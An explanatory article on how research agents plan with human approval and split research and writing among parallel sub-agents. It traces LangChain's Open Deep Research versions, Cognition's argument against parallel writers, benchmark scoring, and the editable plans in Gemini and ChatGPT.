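# Research agents that plan with human approval and divide the research and writing among parallel sub-agents

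## What a research agent does, and which parts can be approved or run in parallel

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and writes in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or web browser, to produce a report with citations. Google released Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity released their own versions two months later. People use these products for market analyses, literature reviews and ordinary consumer questions, and get a report of several thousand words within minutes. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these agents from older systems that retrieve documents through a fixed series of steps and answer from the results. A research agent can change its plan and its searches based on what it finds.

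Some research agents pause after planning so that a person can correct or approve the plan. Some give parts of the work to several sub-agents that run in parallel. The two features work well together because, when a plan lists separate questions, each question can be given to a different sub-agent after approval. Even with both features, it is unclear which parts of research can be divided safely and how much a person has checked by approving a plan.

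### One request from start to finish

A city official might ask a research agent whether a city of 300,000 people should charge drivers for entering the centre. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of answering such a request into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation.

Before the main research starts, the agent settles on a plan, which is a list of questions, steps or sections. Some systems first ask the user clarifying questions and condense the conversation into a research brief, a short statement of the task. The plan for the city might have six sections: traffic, air quality, revenue, trade in the centre, the effect on poorer households, and how the scheme is run. The agent then writes search queries for each section. Zhang and colleagues write the plan as a sequence of subgoals, P = [s₁, …, sₙ], and the queries for subgoal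 sᵢ depend on the whole plan, on sᵢ and on the evidence gathered so far. The process is a loop because new evidence leads to new queries. For example, an agent that reads that a scheme's traffic gains faded after some years can next search for the reason, which it would not have known to look for at the start.

After the agent has opened enough pages and discarded the irrelevant ones, it writes the report by selecting evidence, putting it in order and attaching citations. Many systems add an editing pass after drafting to remove repetition and conflicts between sections.

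Mistakes in the plan affect every later step. If a plan for the city omits enforcement costs, the report will probably omit them too, however good the searches on other topics are. Zhang and colleagues warn that model-made plans are brittle when the question is ambiguous, and that a hallucinated step can cause errors in later ones. They add that researchers often judge plans only by the final result, which makes it hard to tell a poor plan from poor searching. It clearly makes sense to review the plan early, when a correction means changing one line.

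A single agent could carry out the whole run, but web pages, notes and draft text would all have to share its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by the LongCat Team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes two further difficulties. Summarising earlier material to save room may delete a detail whose relevance is not yet clear, and early findings can fix the storyline so that later searches explore less.

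An orchestrator, which some sources call a supervisor or lead agent, therefore divides the task, assigns each part to a sub-agent and receives the results. Each sub-agent works in its own context window. Context isolation means giving each sub-agent only its own material, with no access to what the others read or write. The air-quality sub-agent can fill its window with pollution measurements without crowding out material on other topics. But if the traffic sub-agent finds a flaw in an evaluation that both have read, the air-quality sub-agent has no access to that finding.

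The main elements of this design are older than the commercial products. Assaf Elovic built the open-source GPT Researcher after trying AutoGPT, an early program in which a language model set its own tasks. In *How we built GPT Researcher*, a post that the project's *Archive* dates to September 2023, he complained that AutoGPT fell into endless loops and needed a human at almost every step, so he separated planning from research. According to GPT Researcher's *Introduction*, a planner writes the research questions, execution agents gather material for them in parallel, and the planner then filters the findings and writes the report. STORM, which Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, researches a topic through simulated conversations between a writer and an expert, each from a different perspective.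 It then drafts an outline from them, generates the sections in parallel, and prompts the model to delete repetition from the joined text. Shao and colleagues also tested STORM without the outline stage. The articles then contained 7.4% of the names found in the human-written versions, against 14.1% with the outline, and the grade for coverage fell from 4.88 to 4.37 out of 5. The grade for organisation barely changed (4.82 with the outline, 4.87 without), so on these measures the outline improved coverage more than organisation. According to its release notes, GPT Researcher later used STORM as the model for its own long reports.

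### Three design choices

Research agents differ in who checks the plan. In GPT Researcher's basic design, nobody does, and the planner's questions go straight to the execution agents. LongCat-DeepResearch leaves this check to models. One merges several candidate plans, and another looks for omissions. The early form of LangChain's Open Deep Research had an approval checkpoint, where the pipeline stops until a person accepts or changes what it shows.

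A model can check a plan in seconds, but it may well miss the same things the planner missed. The official in the example knows things that no model can look up, such as the fact that the council has already ruled out cameras. But the official's approval covers little more than the scope of the work, because the checkpoint shows only a list of headings or questions. From that list, the official can notice that enforcement is missing, but can't tell whether good sources on enforcement exist, whether the searches will find them, or whether the sub-agent will read them correctly.

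A designer must also decide what runs in parallel. If only the searching does, the sub-agents return their findings to a central writer. That writer can produce the whole report in one model call (one-shot writing) or write the sections in order, so that later ones can take account of earlier ones (sequential section writing). In parallel section writing, several sub-agents write different sections at the same time. An agent that has read forty pages about air quality can then write about them directly, whereas a central writer often works from a summary that omits some of the details. The central writer, however, can draw on findings from all the topics.

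The parts must then be reconciled. A single writer does this while writing. When sections are written in parallel, an editing pass or the orchestrator has to do it afterwards, or the program just joins the sections end to end. Removing repetition is easier than resolving contradictions, and STORM's final pass only tries to remove repetition. That would not help if, for example, the revenue section predicted twelve million a year and the section on running the scheme assumed eight. An editor with only the draft could see the conflict but couldn't tell which figure was right.

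### What parallel work saves and what it costs

The gain in time is easy to work out with invented numbers. Let planning take 1 minute and editing 2. The six sections take 30 minutes of work in total, and the slowest of them takes 7. One after another, the stages need

1 + 30 + 2 = 33 minutes.

With all six sections running at once, the run lasts only as long as the slowest section requires:

1 + 7 + 2 = 10 minutes.

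Any wait for the approver adds to this time. If the official approves the plan after 2 minutes, the parallel run takes 12 minutes. If the official is in a meeting and answers after 23, it takes 33, as long as the sequential run would have taken with no checkpoint. The sections need 30 minutes of model work whether they run in parallel or in sequence, so running them in parallel saves time but does not by itself save money. Speeding up any of the five faster sections would not shorten the parallel run.

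Parallel searching with a single writer falls in between. Suppose searching takes 18 of the 30 minutes and writing takes the other 12. If the searches run in parallel and the slowest takes 4 minutes, the run lasts 1 + 4 + 12 + 2 = 19 minutes.

Splitting a report into more sections creates more pairs of sections that can repeat or contradict each other. With n sections there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six sections form 15 pairs and twelve form 66. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces one plan with 19 subsections, which form 171 pairs. Many pairs will cause no problems, and sections on traffic and air quality are far more likely to overlap or conflict than sections on air quality and trade. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, while the time saved by dividing the work further soon levels off.

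Sequential writing handles the same 15 pairs as the sections are written. The writer of the second section has one earlier section to consult, the writer of the third has two, and so on up to five for the sixth, for a total of 15. Parallel writing leaves all 15 pairs to the editing pass, which has 2 minutes in the example.

Some sections also depend on the findings of others, and editing can't fix the problems that arise when they are written without those findings. The revenue from a charge depends on how many drivers stop coming, so the revenue sub-agent must either wait for the traffic estimate or make up its own. Some indirect evidence suggests that such dependence is harder for research agents than covering many topics. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded reports from three commercial products and found that scores fell more steeply as the number of dependent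 reasoning steps rose than as the number of topics rose. They compared whole products, so the result helps show which tasks are hard but does not test any particular way of dividing them.

### How reports are scored

Most claims that one arrangement beats another rely on benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge, scoring each report against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. Besides ResearchRubrics, the most important benchmarks here are *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026).

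| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the criteria come from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | The judge model writes and weights them for each task | 100 × target / (target + reference) |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 yes/no criteria drawn from expert-written articles | Share of criteria met |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 weighted criteria written by people | Points earned / maximum points |

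DeepResearch Bench scores reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The judge marks the report under test and a reference report on the same task against every criterion. Du and colleagues adopted this comparison because judges tended to give uniformly high marks to reports marked on their own. A score of 50 means parity with the reference. The scale is compressed because the score is the tested report's share of the two marks combined, so a report marked 8 against a reference marked 6.5 scores 100 × 8 / (8 + 6.5), or about 55. LongCat-DeepResearch's 55.25 thus corresponds to marks roughly a quarter above the reference. The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, so parity is a rather dated standard.

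The criteria in DeepResearch Bench II state the findings a report is expected to contain. For example, a report on shrinking cities must say that a mismatch in the structure of jobs drives workers away, and it gets no credit for merely offering reasons for the loss of labour. Of the systems that Li and colleagues tested in late 2025, OpenAI's scored highest, at 45.4%. It met 89% of the criteria for presentation but only 40% of those for information recall, so good presentation is poor evidence that the research is complete. LongCat-DeepResearch has since reached 51.35%, and the top score on Mercor's undated leaderboard for *DeepResearch Bench II*, which uses 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%.

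ResearchRubrics gives each criterion a weight between −5 and 5 and allows half credit. A rubric for the city report might give 5 points for a clear recommendation, 3 for discussing poorer households and −4 for an invented statistic. A report that makes the recommendation, earns half credit on households and invents a statistic would score (5 + 1.5 − 4) / 8, or 31%. Negative weights help by letting errors lower the score, but they cover only the errors that the rubric's author foresaw. Longer reports tended to score higher, with a modest correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI products. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because longer reports contained more content or because the scoring was biased towards length.

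None of these scores establishes that a report is true. When a criterion names only a topic, a judge without the relevant knowledge will pass a wrong answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a medical criterion that requires a brief description of the common causes of muscle weakness in infants, which a confident list of the wrong causes could satisfy. Their own criteria avoid this problem for the facts they list, about 71 per task, but a false sentence about anything else doesn't lower the report's score.

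Checking citations has limited value because a page can support a statement and still be wrong, as both Li and colleagues and the LongCat report point out. DeepResearch Bench has a separate procedure in which a model extracts each statement with its cited page and decides whether the page supports it. In the original tests, 90% of Perplexity's citations and 81% of Gemini's passed, though Gemini supplied more than three times as many supported citations. If the operator of a road-charging scheme exaggerates its success, a report that repeats the claim and links to it will pass the citation check.

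Judge models also make mistakes. Li and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human markers on 91.75% of verdicts across ten reports. At 71 criteria per task, that means about six disagreements in an average report. GPT-5 agreed with the human markers on 88.36%. Papers also use different judges. The LongCat team used GPT-5.5 for DeepResearch Bench, while *Dr.Credit* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a difference of a point or two between papers may be due to the judge alone.

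Newer benchmarks have improved how coverage is measured more than how truth is measured. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores how many major directions a report covers and how far it follows each one; the best of 16 agents reached 57.04%. *DEER* (2025) grades report quality and also fact-checks individual claims. *RubricAtlas* (2026) excludes the validity of arguments from its completeness scores because its general rules for judging validity still need testing.

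## LangChain's Open Deep Research: from parallel section writers to one writer

LangChain, which makes open-source tools for building applications on language models, began its research agent, Open Deep Research, in late 2024 and had rebuilt it twice by July 2025. The agent originally had an approval checkpoint and wrote sections in parallel, but LangChain later dropped both features. The code is public, so anyone can trace what the approver saw and what each writer received.

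Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 20 November 2024. Martin (2025), the original developer, found in 2023 that models called tools unreliably and had small context windows. So he built a workflow, a program in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls a language model at some of them. He assumed that every request should be turned into a list of report sections, that parallel work would make the research fast, and that the research would be more reliable if the models did not call tools themselves.

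### The graph version and its approval checkpoint

The workflow runs on LangGraph, a LangChain library that represents a program as a graph whose nodes are steps. DataHub's *Open Deep Research* reproduces the source code of version 0.0.15, from the first half of 2025.

A run begins with a step named `generate_report_plan`. The user enters a topic, a model writes two search queries, and the program runs them to collect background for the plan. A planner model (OpenAI's o3-mini by default) then drafts a list of sections, each with a name, a short description, and a field marking whether it needs web research. By default the outline has an introduction, several body sections and a conclusion, and the planner has instructions to avoid overlap between sections.

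The run pauses at the next step, `human_feedback`. The user sees the name, description and research entry of every section, and is asked whether the plan meets their needs. Research starts if the user replies with the Boolean value True. Any text reply, even the word "true", counts as a comment and sends the program back to the planning step to draft a new plan. The user can accept or comment on each new plan, for as many rounds as they like.

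The user's comments have limited influence on the plan. When the planner writes a new draft, it receives all the comments so far but not the plan they refer to. Suppose the city official from the road-charging example replies, "Keep the six sections and add one on enforcement costs." The planner doesn't have the six sections, so it drafts the whole plan again, and sections the official liked may come back changed. The comments also don't affect the background searches, because the model that writes those queries receives only the topic and the standard report structure. The official still sees the new plan before any writing starts.

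When users accept the outline, they also accept how the work will be divided, because the program starts one writer for each section marked for research. These writers can't see each other's work. The request for approval doesn't include this information.

### What each section writer received

For each researched section, a model writes two search queries from the report's topic and the section's description, the program runs them, and a writer model drafts the section in at most 200 words. The planner model then passes or fails the draft. If the draft fails, the planner supplies follow-up queries, and the writer revises the draft with the new search results but without the original ones. By default, a section gets at most two rounds of searching, after which the program accepts it whatever its grade.

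Once these sections are complete, separate model calls write the introduction and conclusion in parallel from the finished text. The program then joins everything in outline order, separated by blank lines, without an editing pass. A report with four researched sections would come to at most 4 × 200 + 100 + 150 = 1,050 words, not counting the lists of sources.

| Who | Receives | Does not receive |
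|---|---|---|
| Approver | Name, description and research entry of every section | The search results behind the plan |
| Section writer | Report topic, its own section's name and description, its own search results, any earlier draft | The other sections, the rest of the outline, the approver's comments |
| Grader | Report topic, the section's description, the draft | The search results, the other sections |
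| Writer of the introduction or conclusion | Report topic, its own section's name and description, all the researched sections | The search results, the approver's comments |

The approver's comments therefore reach a section writer only if the planner includes them in that section's description. If the official comments that the council has ruled out cameras, and the planner adds this only to the enforcement section's description, the revenue writer may still assume cameras in its estimate. The grader would not catch this. It can judge whether a draft covers its topic, but without the search results it can't check the draft against the source pages. The conclusion writer has both sections and could detect the conflict, but it can't change either section.

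The graph version wrote its sections in parallel, though descriptions of it disagree. In the README, LangChain described a sequential process that created sections one by one. Socket's *open-deep-research* reproduces the README of version 0.0.16, which also calls the process sequential, while DataHub's *LangGraph Deep Research* describes the section work as parallel. Martin also recalls parallel writing in the original release. In the code of version 0.0.15, `human_feedback` returns a list with one `Send` command per researched section after approval, and LangGraph runs those commands concurrently. The process is sequential only within a section, where searching, writing and grading follow one another.

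### The multi-agent version, without the approval stop

Models became better at calling tools during the winter of 2024–25, but the fixed workflow could not take advantage of this. It also turned every request into report sections, whether or not that suited the question. Martin moved to a multi-agent version in which an orchestrator and its sub-agents decide when to search.

The orchestrator has instructions to search once for background, ask the user one set of questions, and then list the sections. As soon as it produces the list, the program starts a sub-agent for each section, so the user never gets to accept or reject the outline. The safeguard is also weaker than in the graph version, where the code halts the run until the user replies. Here only the prompt requires the orchestrator to ask the user anything, and the model can fail to follow it.

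The sub-agents receive even less information than the graph version's section writers. In version 0.0.15, each one starts with only the description of its own section and general research instructions, without the topic of the whole report or the user's answers. If the official has explained in the chat that the city has 300,000 people, a sub-agent receives that fact only when the orchestrator repeats it in the description. The sub-agent searches until it has at least three sources and judges that it has enough information, then writes up to 200 words. The orchestrator receives the finished sections and adds an introduction and a conclusion.

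LangChain recommended the graph version when quality and accuracy mattered most, and the multi-agent version for faster reports with less user involvement. The repository had a test script for comparing the two, but the README contained no results from it. According to Martin, the move to agents did not fix the reports' main problem. They were still disjoint because sub-agents still wrote the sections in parallel.

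Neither he nor LangChain has defined "disjoint", but an example report in LangChain's repository, on obesity among young adults in the United States, shows what it might mean. The report very probably came from the graph version, because it draws on a search of academic preprints, and the multi-agent version could then search only through Tavily, a general web search service. Three of its sections, not including the one on the built environment, contain the claim that features of the built environment explain 72–90% of the variation in obesity across US cities. The section on socioeconomic causes also opens with the claim that disadvantaged neighbourhoods have rates up to 90% higher than affluent ones. That looks like a misreading of the same figure, since a share of variation explained is not a difference in rates. A writer with the whole report in view would probably have noticed the repetition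 and moved the figure to the section on the built environment. One report can't show how common such faults were.

### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

Both Martin and LangChain explain the trouble with an argument from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It assigns the moving background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. A final agent must then combine the two mismatched pieces.

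Yan thinks it is not enough to give every sub-agent a copy of the original task. In real use the task is usually a conversation of several turns, and the orchestrator has often used tools to decide how to divide the work, so details that affect what a subtask means may be anywhere in that history. He recommends sharing an agent's full history, including its tool calls, rather than just single messages.

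Sharing the full record with every sub-agent can prevent the misunderstanding about the scenery, but sub-agents working at the same time can still make conflicting choices. Two that understand the task perfectly may draw the bird and the background in different visual styles, because nobody prescribed a style and neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's general principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

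His default is therefore a single agent that works in one continuous thread. For very long tasks, he suggests adding a model that compresses the history into its main events and decisions, which he admits is hard to get right. He also considers letting parallel agents talk through their differences, as engineers do, but judges that the agents of 2025 could not do this reliably. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a set of notes on the company's position, lists duplicated code among the typical results of parallel work. The obesity report has a similar fault, with the same figure appearing in three sections.

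Both parts of the argument apply to LangChain's early versions. The section writers lacked the outline and the user's comments, which LangChain could easily have given them. With the outline, a writer might have left the 72–90% figure to the section on the built environment. But an outline can't include decisions that the other writers haven't made yet.

Yan's evidence is thin, however. His game example is invented, he gives no measurements, and his experience is with software, where conflicts differ from those in reports. When two parts of a program don't fit, the program often fails in a way that someone notices. Incompatible sections in a report usually do less damage, but they're more likely to go unnoticed because the report still looks finished.

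### An invented example: one market, two definitions

Suppose a user asks the graph version for a report on the European market for electric cargo bikes. All the names and figures here are made up. The outline includes these two entries, both marked as needing research:

- **Market size.** Current sales and expected growth.
- **Leading manufacturers.** The largest firms and their shares of the market.

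The entries don't overlap, and the order is sensible. The user replies True.

The writer of the section on market size finds a trade association's report that puts electric cargo bike sales to households and businesses at €2 billion a year. The writer of the section on manufacturers finds an analyst's study that covers only sales to businesses, a €500 million market in which the largest firm has a 30% share. Each writer has 200 words, and neither explains which sales "the market" includes.

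A reader who wants to know how much the largest firm sells will combine the two sections:

30% × €2,000 million = €600 million.

The analyst's study supports a quarter of that:

30% × €500 million = €150 million.

No check in the pipeline is likely to catch this conflict. Each sentence accurately reflects the page it cites, so both would pass a citation check. The grader checks one section at a time, and each section covers its topic. The conclusion writer receives both sections, but they leave out the words that would reveal the conflict. It may even make the problem worse by putting €2,000 million and 30% side by side in a summary table.

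The user approved two section topics, and the writers chose their definitions of sales afterward. The user could have prevented the error only by asking for a definition before any section writer had opened a source, which requires knowing in advance that the industry counts its sales in two ways. A specialist might know this. A definition in the original report topic would have reached both writers. Writers never see the user's comments on the outline, so a definition added there would have reached them only if the next planning step had included it in both section descriptions.

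Giving both writers the whole outline wouldn't have helped much, because the word "market" is just as vague in the outline. Writing the sections in sequence would have had a better chance of working, because the writer of the section on manufacturers would have seen the €2,000 million figure next to an analyst's total of €500 million, and could have explained the difference or searched for a matching share.

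### The redesign of July 2025

LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) presents a third design, which divides a run into scoping, research and writing. During scoping, a chat model asks the user for missing context if necessary, then condenses the conversation into a research brief. If an orchestrator finds independent sub-topics in the brief, it assigns each one to a sub-agent with a separate context window. Each sub-agent researches only its own sub-topic.

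When a sub-agent finishes searching, it makes one more model call to turn its raw material, which includes irrelevant pages and failed searches, into a clean answer with citations rather than a section of the report. The orchestrator compares these answers with the brief and can start more sub-agents to fill gaps. When it judges the findings sufficient, a single model call writes the whole report from the brief and all the findings.

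LangChain attributes the change to its own experience with parallel section writing, which was fast but poorly coordinated and produced disjoint reports. It publishes no measurements to support this, such as counts of repetitions or contradictions, or scores for reports from before and after. Martin gives one benchmark result for the redesign, 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which was then in the top ten. That score means the system's reports received marks about 23% below those of the reference reports. He gives no score for the earlier versions, and a comparison with them would not have isolated the effect of a single writer, because the redesign also changed how the system planned, divided the research and followed up on gaps. Other researchers have since tested one-shot writing more directly.

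The diagnosis is still believable. Martin had already replaced the fixed workflow with agents but kept the parallel writing, and the fault persisted. This suggests that the rigid workflow was not the main cause, although the only evidence is one developer's impression of the reports.

In the cargo-bike example, one writer would receive both sets of findings. It could state that the largest firm has 30% of sales to businesses, and that sales to businesses are a quarter of all sales. This works only if the definitions reach the writer. Socket lists the default settings of version 0.0.16, in which a small model (GPT-4.1 nano) summarises the search results, a somewhat larger one (GPT-4.1 mini) compresses each sub-agent's findings, and GPT-4.1 writes the report. If either of the smaller models drops the phrase "sold to businesses", the writer again has two figures without their definitions. The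 sub-agents still choose their sources in isolation and so still make unstated decisions, but the redesign gives one model a chance to reconcile them before it writes the report.

Clarifying questions also replaced approval of an outline. LangChain describes no step where the user approves the brief or sees a list of sections, and it doesn't explain why it dropped the checkpoint. One likely reason is that the new system has no fixed outline to show. The orchestrator may order research on new topics after reading the first findings, so any headings listed at the start could change.

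The user's answers to the questions go into the brief, which the final writer receives, whereas in the graph version the section writers never saw the user's comments. Asking whether to include sales to households could also have prevented the error about cargo bikes. But the user now depends on a model to ask about the right things. An outline can show an official that enforcement costs are missing, but three questions about traffic and revenue would not. IDRBench, a later benchmark of how research agents use answers from users, builds on this redesigned pipeline.

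### Why the searching stayed parallel

LangChain accepted only part of Cognition's argument. It agrees that coordination is a risk when the outputs of several agents have to work together, as in building an application. But it sees less risk in gathering material on separate sub-topics, and it reports that a single agent did this work worse than several agents did.

LangChain's example is a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety, covering their philosophical frameworks, research priorities and views of the alignment problem. The single agent searched for all three companies at once and received the results as one long text. It then sent another round of three unrelated queries, including one on OpenAI's recursive reward modelling and one on DeepMind's statements about political philosophy. Its context window held material on all three companies in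 every round, although what it had read about OpenAI did not help it write the next query about DeepMind. LangChain also observed that the agent made fewer searches per company before stopping. Sub-agents that each research one company don't have the other companies' material in their context windows, and they can run at the same time. LangChain notes that Anthropic had reported benefits from a similar arrangement.

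LangChain refers to its own evaluations but again publishes no figures to support this observation. The example also suits dividing the work, because the user has named the three companies and the points of comparison, which leaves the sub-agents few shared decisions. A request to find out which company takes safety most seriously would be harder to divide. Each sub-agent would have to decide what counts as evidence of seriousness, and the three could easily return material that can't be compared. LangChain lets the orchestrator decide whether to divide a brief and gives it rules of thumb for doing so.

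Cognition later moved closer to this position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that the company now runs systems in which several agents contribute to a task but only one writes. He still objects to parallel writers, and he observes that most multi-agent systems limit their sub-agents to reading, such as searching the web or a codebase. LangChain's redesign has the same structure.

Some of what Cognition learned goes against the earlier advice to share as much context as possible. A separate agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, roughly 58% of them severe. According to Yan, the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer then has to reason from the code itself, can question instructions that the writer simply followed, and works with a much shorter text. Devin then uses its knowledge of the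 user's wishes to decide which findings matter. These are the company's own figures, and Yan gives no numbers for a reviewer that shares the writer's context. Still, isolation seems to harm agents that must make compatible choices but may help an agent whose job is to find faults.

Cognition has also begun to let a managing agent divide larger projects among child agents, which is somewhat at odds with the rule of a single writer. Yan describes several failures that took dedicated work to reduce. Managers gave instructions that were too detailed for how little they knew of the code, and agents wrongly assumed that their child agents had certain information. By default, child agents did not send the manager messages to pass on to the others. Yan describes it as still an open problem how a child agent can report a discovery that should change the others' work. Parallel research has the same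 problem, as with the flawed evaluation in the road-charging example.

### The project in late 2026

LangChain keeps Open Deep Research available but no longer seems to develop it much. RepoPilot's *langchain-ai/open_deep_research* (2026), an automated analysis from May, rates the project as healthy and actively maintained, yet the ten latest changes it lists are all automated dependency updates. LangChain had moved the graph and multi-agent versions to a legacy folder by version 0.0.16.

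LangChain has shifted its attention to Deep Agents, which it recommends for complex, open-ended, long-running tasks. Its current guide to building a research agent with Deep Agents, *Build a deep research agent*, keeps the single-writer design. The orchestrator writes a to-do list, hands all the research to sub-agents and writes the report itself.

The guide divides the research much less readily than the early versions did. The graph version started a separate writer for every researched section, and the redesign allowed up to five sub-agents at once by default. The guide defaults to one sub-agent, even for a broad request such as a summary of the history of the internet, and allows at most three at a time. Its instructions reserve parallel work for clearly separate aspects and explicit comparisons, such as comparing the safety approaches of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with one sub-agent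 for each. They warn against splitting a subject into an overview, its techniques and its applications. LangChain says it prefers a single sub-agent because one comprehensive task uses fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, than several narrow ones.

The guide's workflow has no step for a person to approve the plan. LangChain still recommends LangGraph for systems that need human involvement, so developers can add such a step. In the guide, the orchestrator saves the user's request to a file at the start, then rereads it after writing the report to check that the report covers every part of the request.

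## Gemini and ChatGPT: letting the user edit the research plan

LangChain dropped its approval step in July 2025, but Google and OpenAI let users edit the plan before the research starts. Google has offered this in Gemini Deep Research since December 2024. OpenAI began with clarifying questions in February 2025 and added an editable plan a year later. Unlike LangChain's early version, neither asks the user to approve an outline of the report.

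### Gemini's plan card

*How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a talk by two members of the Gemini team, gives the example of a venture capitalist considering an investment in nuclear power. The investor asks Gemini about the latest breakthroughs in small nuclear reactors and about interesting companies in the supply chain. Before searching, Gemini shows a card headed "Small Nuclear Reactor Advancements", with three stages (Research Websites, Analyze Results, Create Report) and two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research".

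The investor can press "Edit plan" or type a change into the chat, and Gemini proposes a revised plan. The team demonstrated this in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025) by asking Gemini to explain how milk and meat regulations differ between the United States and Europe. When one of the speakers asked for an extra step, Gemini added a seventh, on labelling requirements. LangChain's planner would have redrafted the whole outline without seeing the earlier version.

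A run took about five minutes, so the team wanted to know what the user meant before starting one. Someone who types "tell me about batteries" may want recent innovations or one particular chemistry. The team chose to show a plan rather than have Gemini ask questions as an intern would, because it thought people new to a subject often don't know what to ask for. A user who reads a plan that mentions permitted additives and labelling learns a little about food regulation and can correct the plan. People used to instant chat replies also learn from the card that this one will take longer.

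The team describes the accepted plan as a "contract", but it covers topics rather than individual searches. After the user presses "Start research", the model works out which steps it can do in parallel. It then searches, opens pages and decides what to do next from what it has read. In the food example, it might find a list of additives that the European Commission permits and then check whether the US Food and Drug Administration permits them too. The plan could not have included that check, because it depends on what the first search finds. The model outlines the report only after the research, then drafts and criticises it, so the user never approves the report's sections.

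While Gemini works, the user can see and open the websites it is reading. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* also describes a panel that shows what the model has learned so far and its next steps. The finished report has separate lists of the sources Gemini read and the sources it used. But in early 2025, Latent Space noted that both Gemini and ChatGPT locked the conversation during a run, so the user could not edit the plan until the run ended.

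The consumer version still had the same two buttons in early 2026. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user can first choose the sources. Google Search is on by default, and the user can turn it off or add Gmail or Drive. Gemini then writes the plan, and the user edits it or starts the research, which usually takes five to ten minutes.

### Collaborative planning for developers

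In April 2026 Google added a similar step to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Gemini. It is optional, and without it the agent starts researching at once. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer documentation, explains it with a request about TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI:

1. The program sends the request "Do some research on Google TPUs" with a setting named `collaborative_planning` switched to true. The agent returns a plan and does no further research.
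2. The program sends a comment, for example asking for more on competing hardware and less on history. It includes the identifier of the previous exchange and leaves the setting on true. The agent returns a revised plan, and the program can repeat this step as often as the user likes.
3. The program sends the identifier of the latest plan with the setting switched to false. The agent carries out the research and returns the report.

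The setting determines whether the research starts, regardless of what the user writes. Schmid (2026), in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, warns that a message such as "go ahead" has no effect while the setting is still true. LangChain's graph version also depended on the exact value True.

Programmers can also make the opposite mistake and start the research when the user only wanted a new draft. Schmid tells them to approve a plan by explicitly setting the value to false, but according to Google, leaving the setting out also approves it. A program that passes on the user's comment but omits the setting would therefore approve the plan.

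These three steps don't require a person, either. A program can request a plan and approve it a second later without showing it to anyone. Here, each developer has to build the card and buttons that Google provides in the consumer version.

The procedure has changed little since April. An earlier edition of the documentation, Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* (May 2026), labelled collaborative planning a preview. The current edition no longer does, although both versions of the agent still have "preview" in their names. Google has also moved the text of the plan from the `outputs` field, which Schmid's code reads, to `steps`, which the current examples use.

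### ChatGPT: from clarifying questions to an editable plan

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. The user enters a request, leaves the agent to work for 5 to 30 minutes, and can follow a summary of its steps and sources in a sidebar (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025).

The launch version also asked questions before it started. The reviewer in Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* requested a report on how publishers can benefit from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media services that can exchange posts. ChatGPT asked four questions, including whether the reviewer meant a traditional or a digital-only publisher and how technical the comparison of two competing protocols should be. It began work once it had the answers. *Agents Go Deep*, another account of the launch, describes the same sequence.

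As in LangChain's redesign, the user depended on the model to ask about the right things and had no plan to correct.

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users edit a research plan before the run and adjust its direction along the way, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). It also announced that day that users could interrupt the agent with new instructions or sources and restrict its searches to sites they trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that the underlying model changed too, replacing o3 and o4-mini. Any improvement in reports after the update might therefore have had little to do with the editable plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* set 26 March 2026 as the date for removing the old mode.

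According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent may still ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan, which the user can review and modify. During the run, the user can interrupt to change the focus or the sources the agent may use. The finished report comes with a list of sources and a history of the agent's activity.

OpenAI's help page contains no example of a plan, so it's unclear whether a plan lists questions, searches or sections of the report. The page also doesn't specify whether the research waits until the user accepts the plan. If it doesn't wait, the research could start without the approval of a user who looks away for a moment.

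OpenAI has since built similar controls into its ordinary chat models. GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, can show a plan at the start of a long answer so that the user can redirect the model while it works.

### What the user approves and what stays hidden

| Version | Before the research | During the research |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Research plan, which the user can edit; choice of source types | Websites and the model's next intentions |
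| Gemini API | Research plan, if the developer requests one | Summaries of the model's reasoning, if the developer requests them |
| ChatGPT, February 2025 | Clarifying questions | Summary of steps and sources |
| ChatGPT, since February 2026 | Research plan, which the user can edit; choice of sites, files and apps; possibly questions | Live progress; the user can change the focus and the sources |

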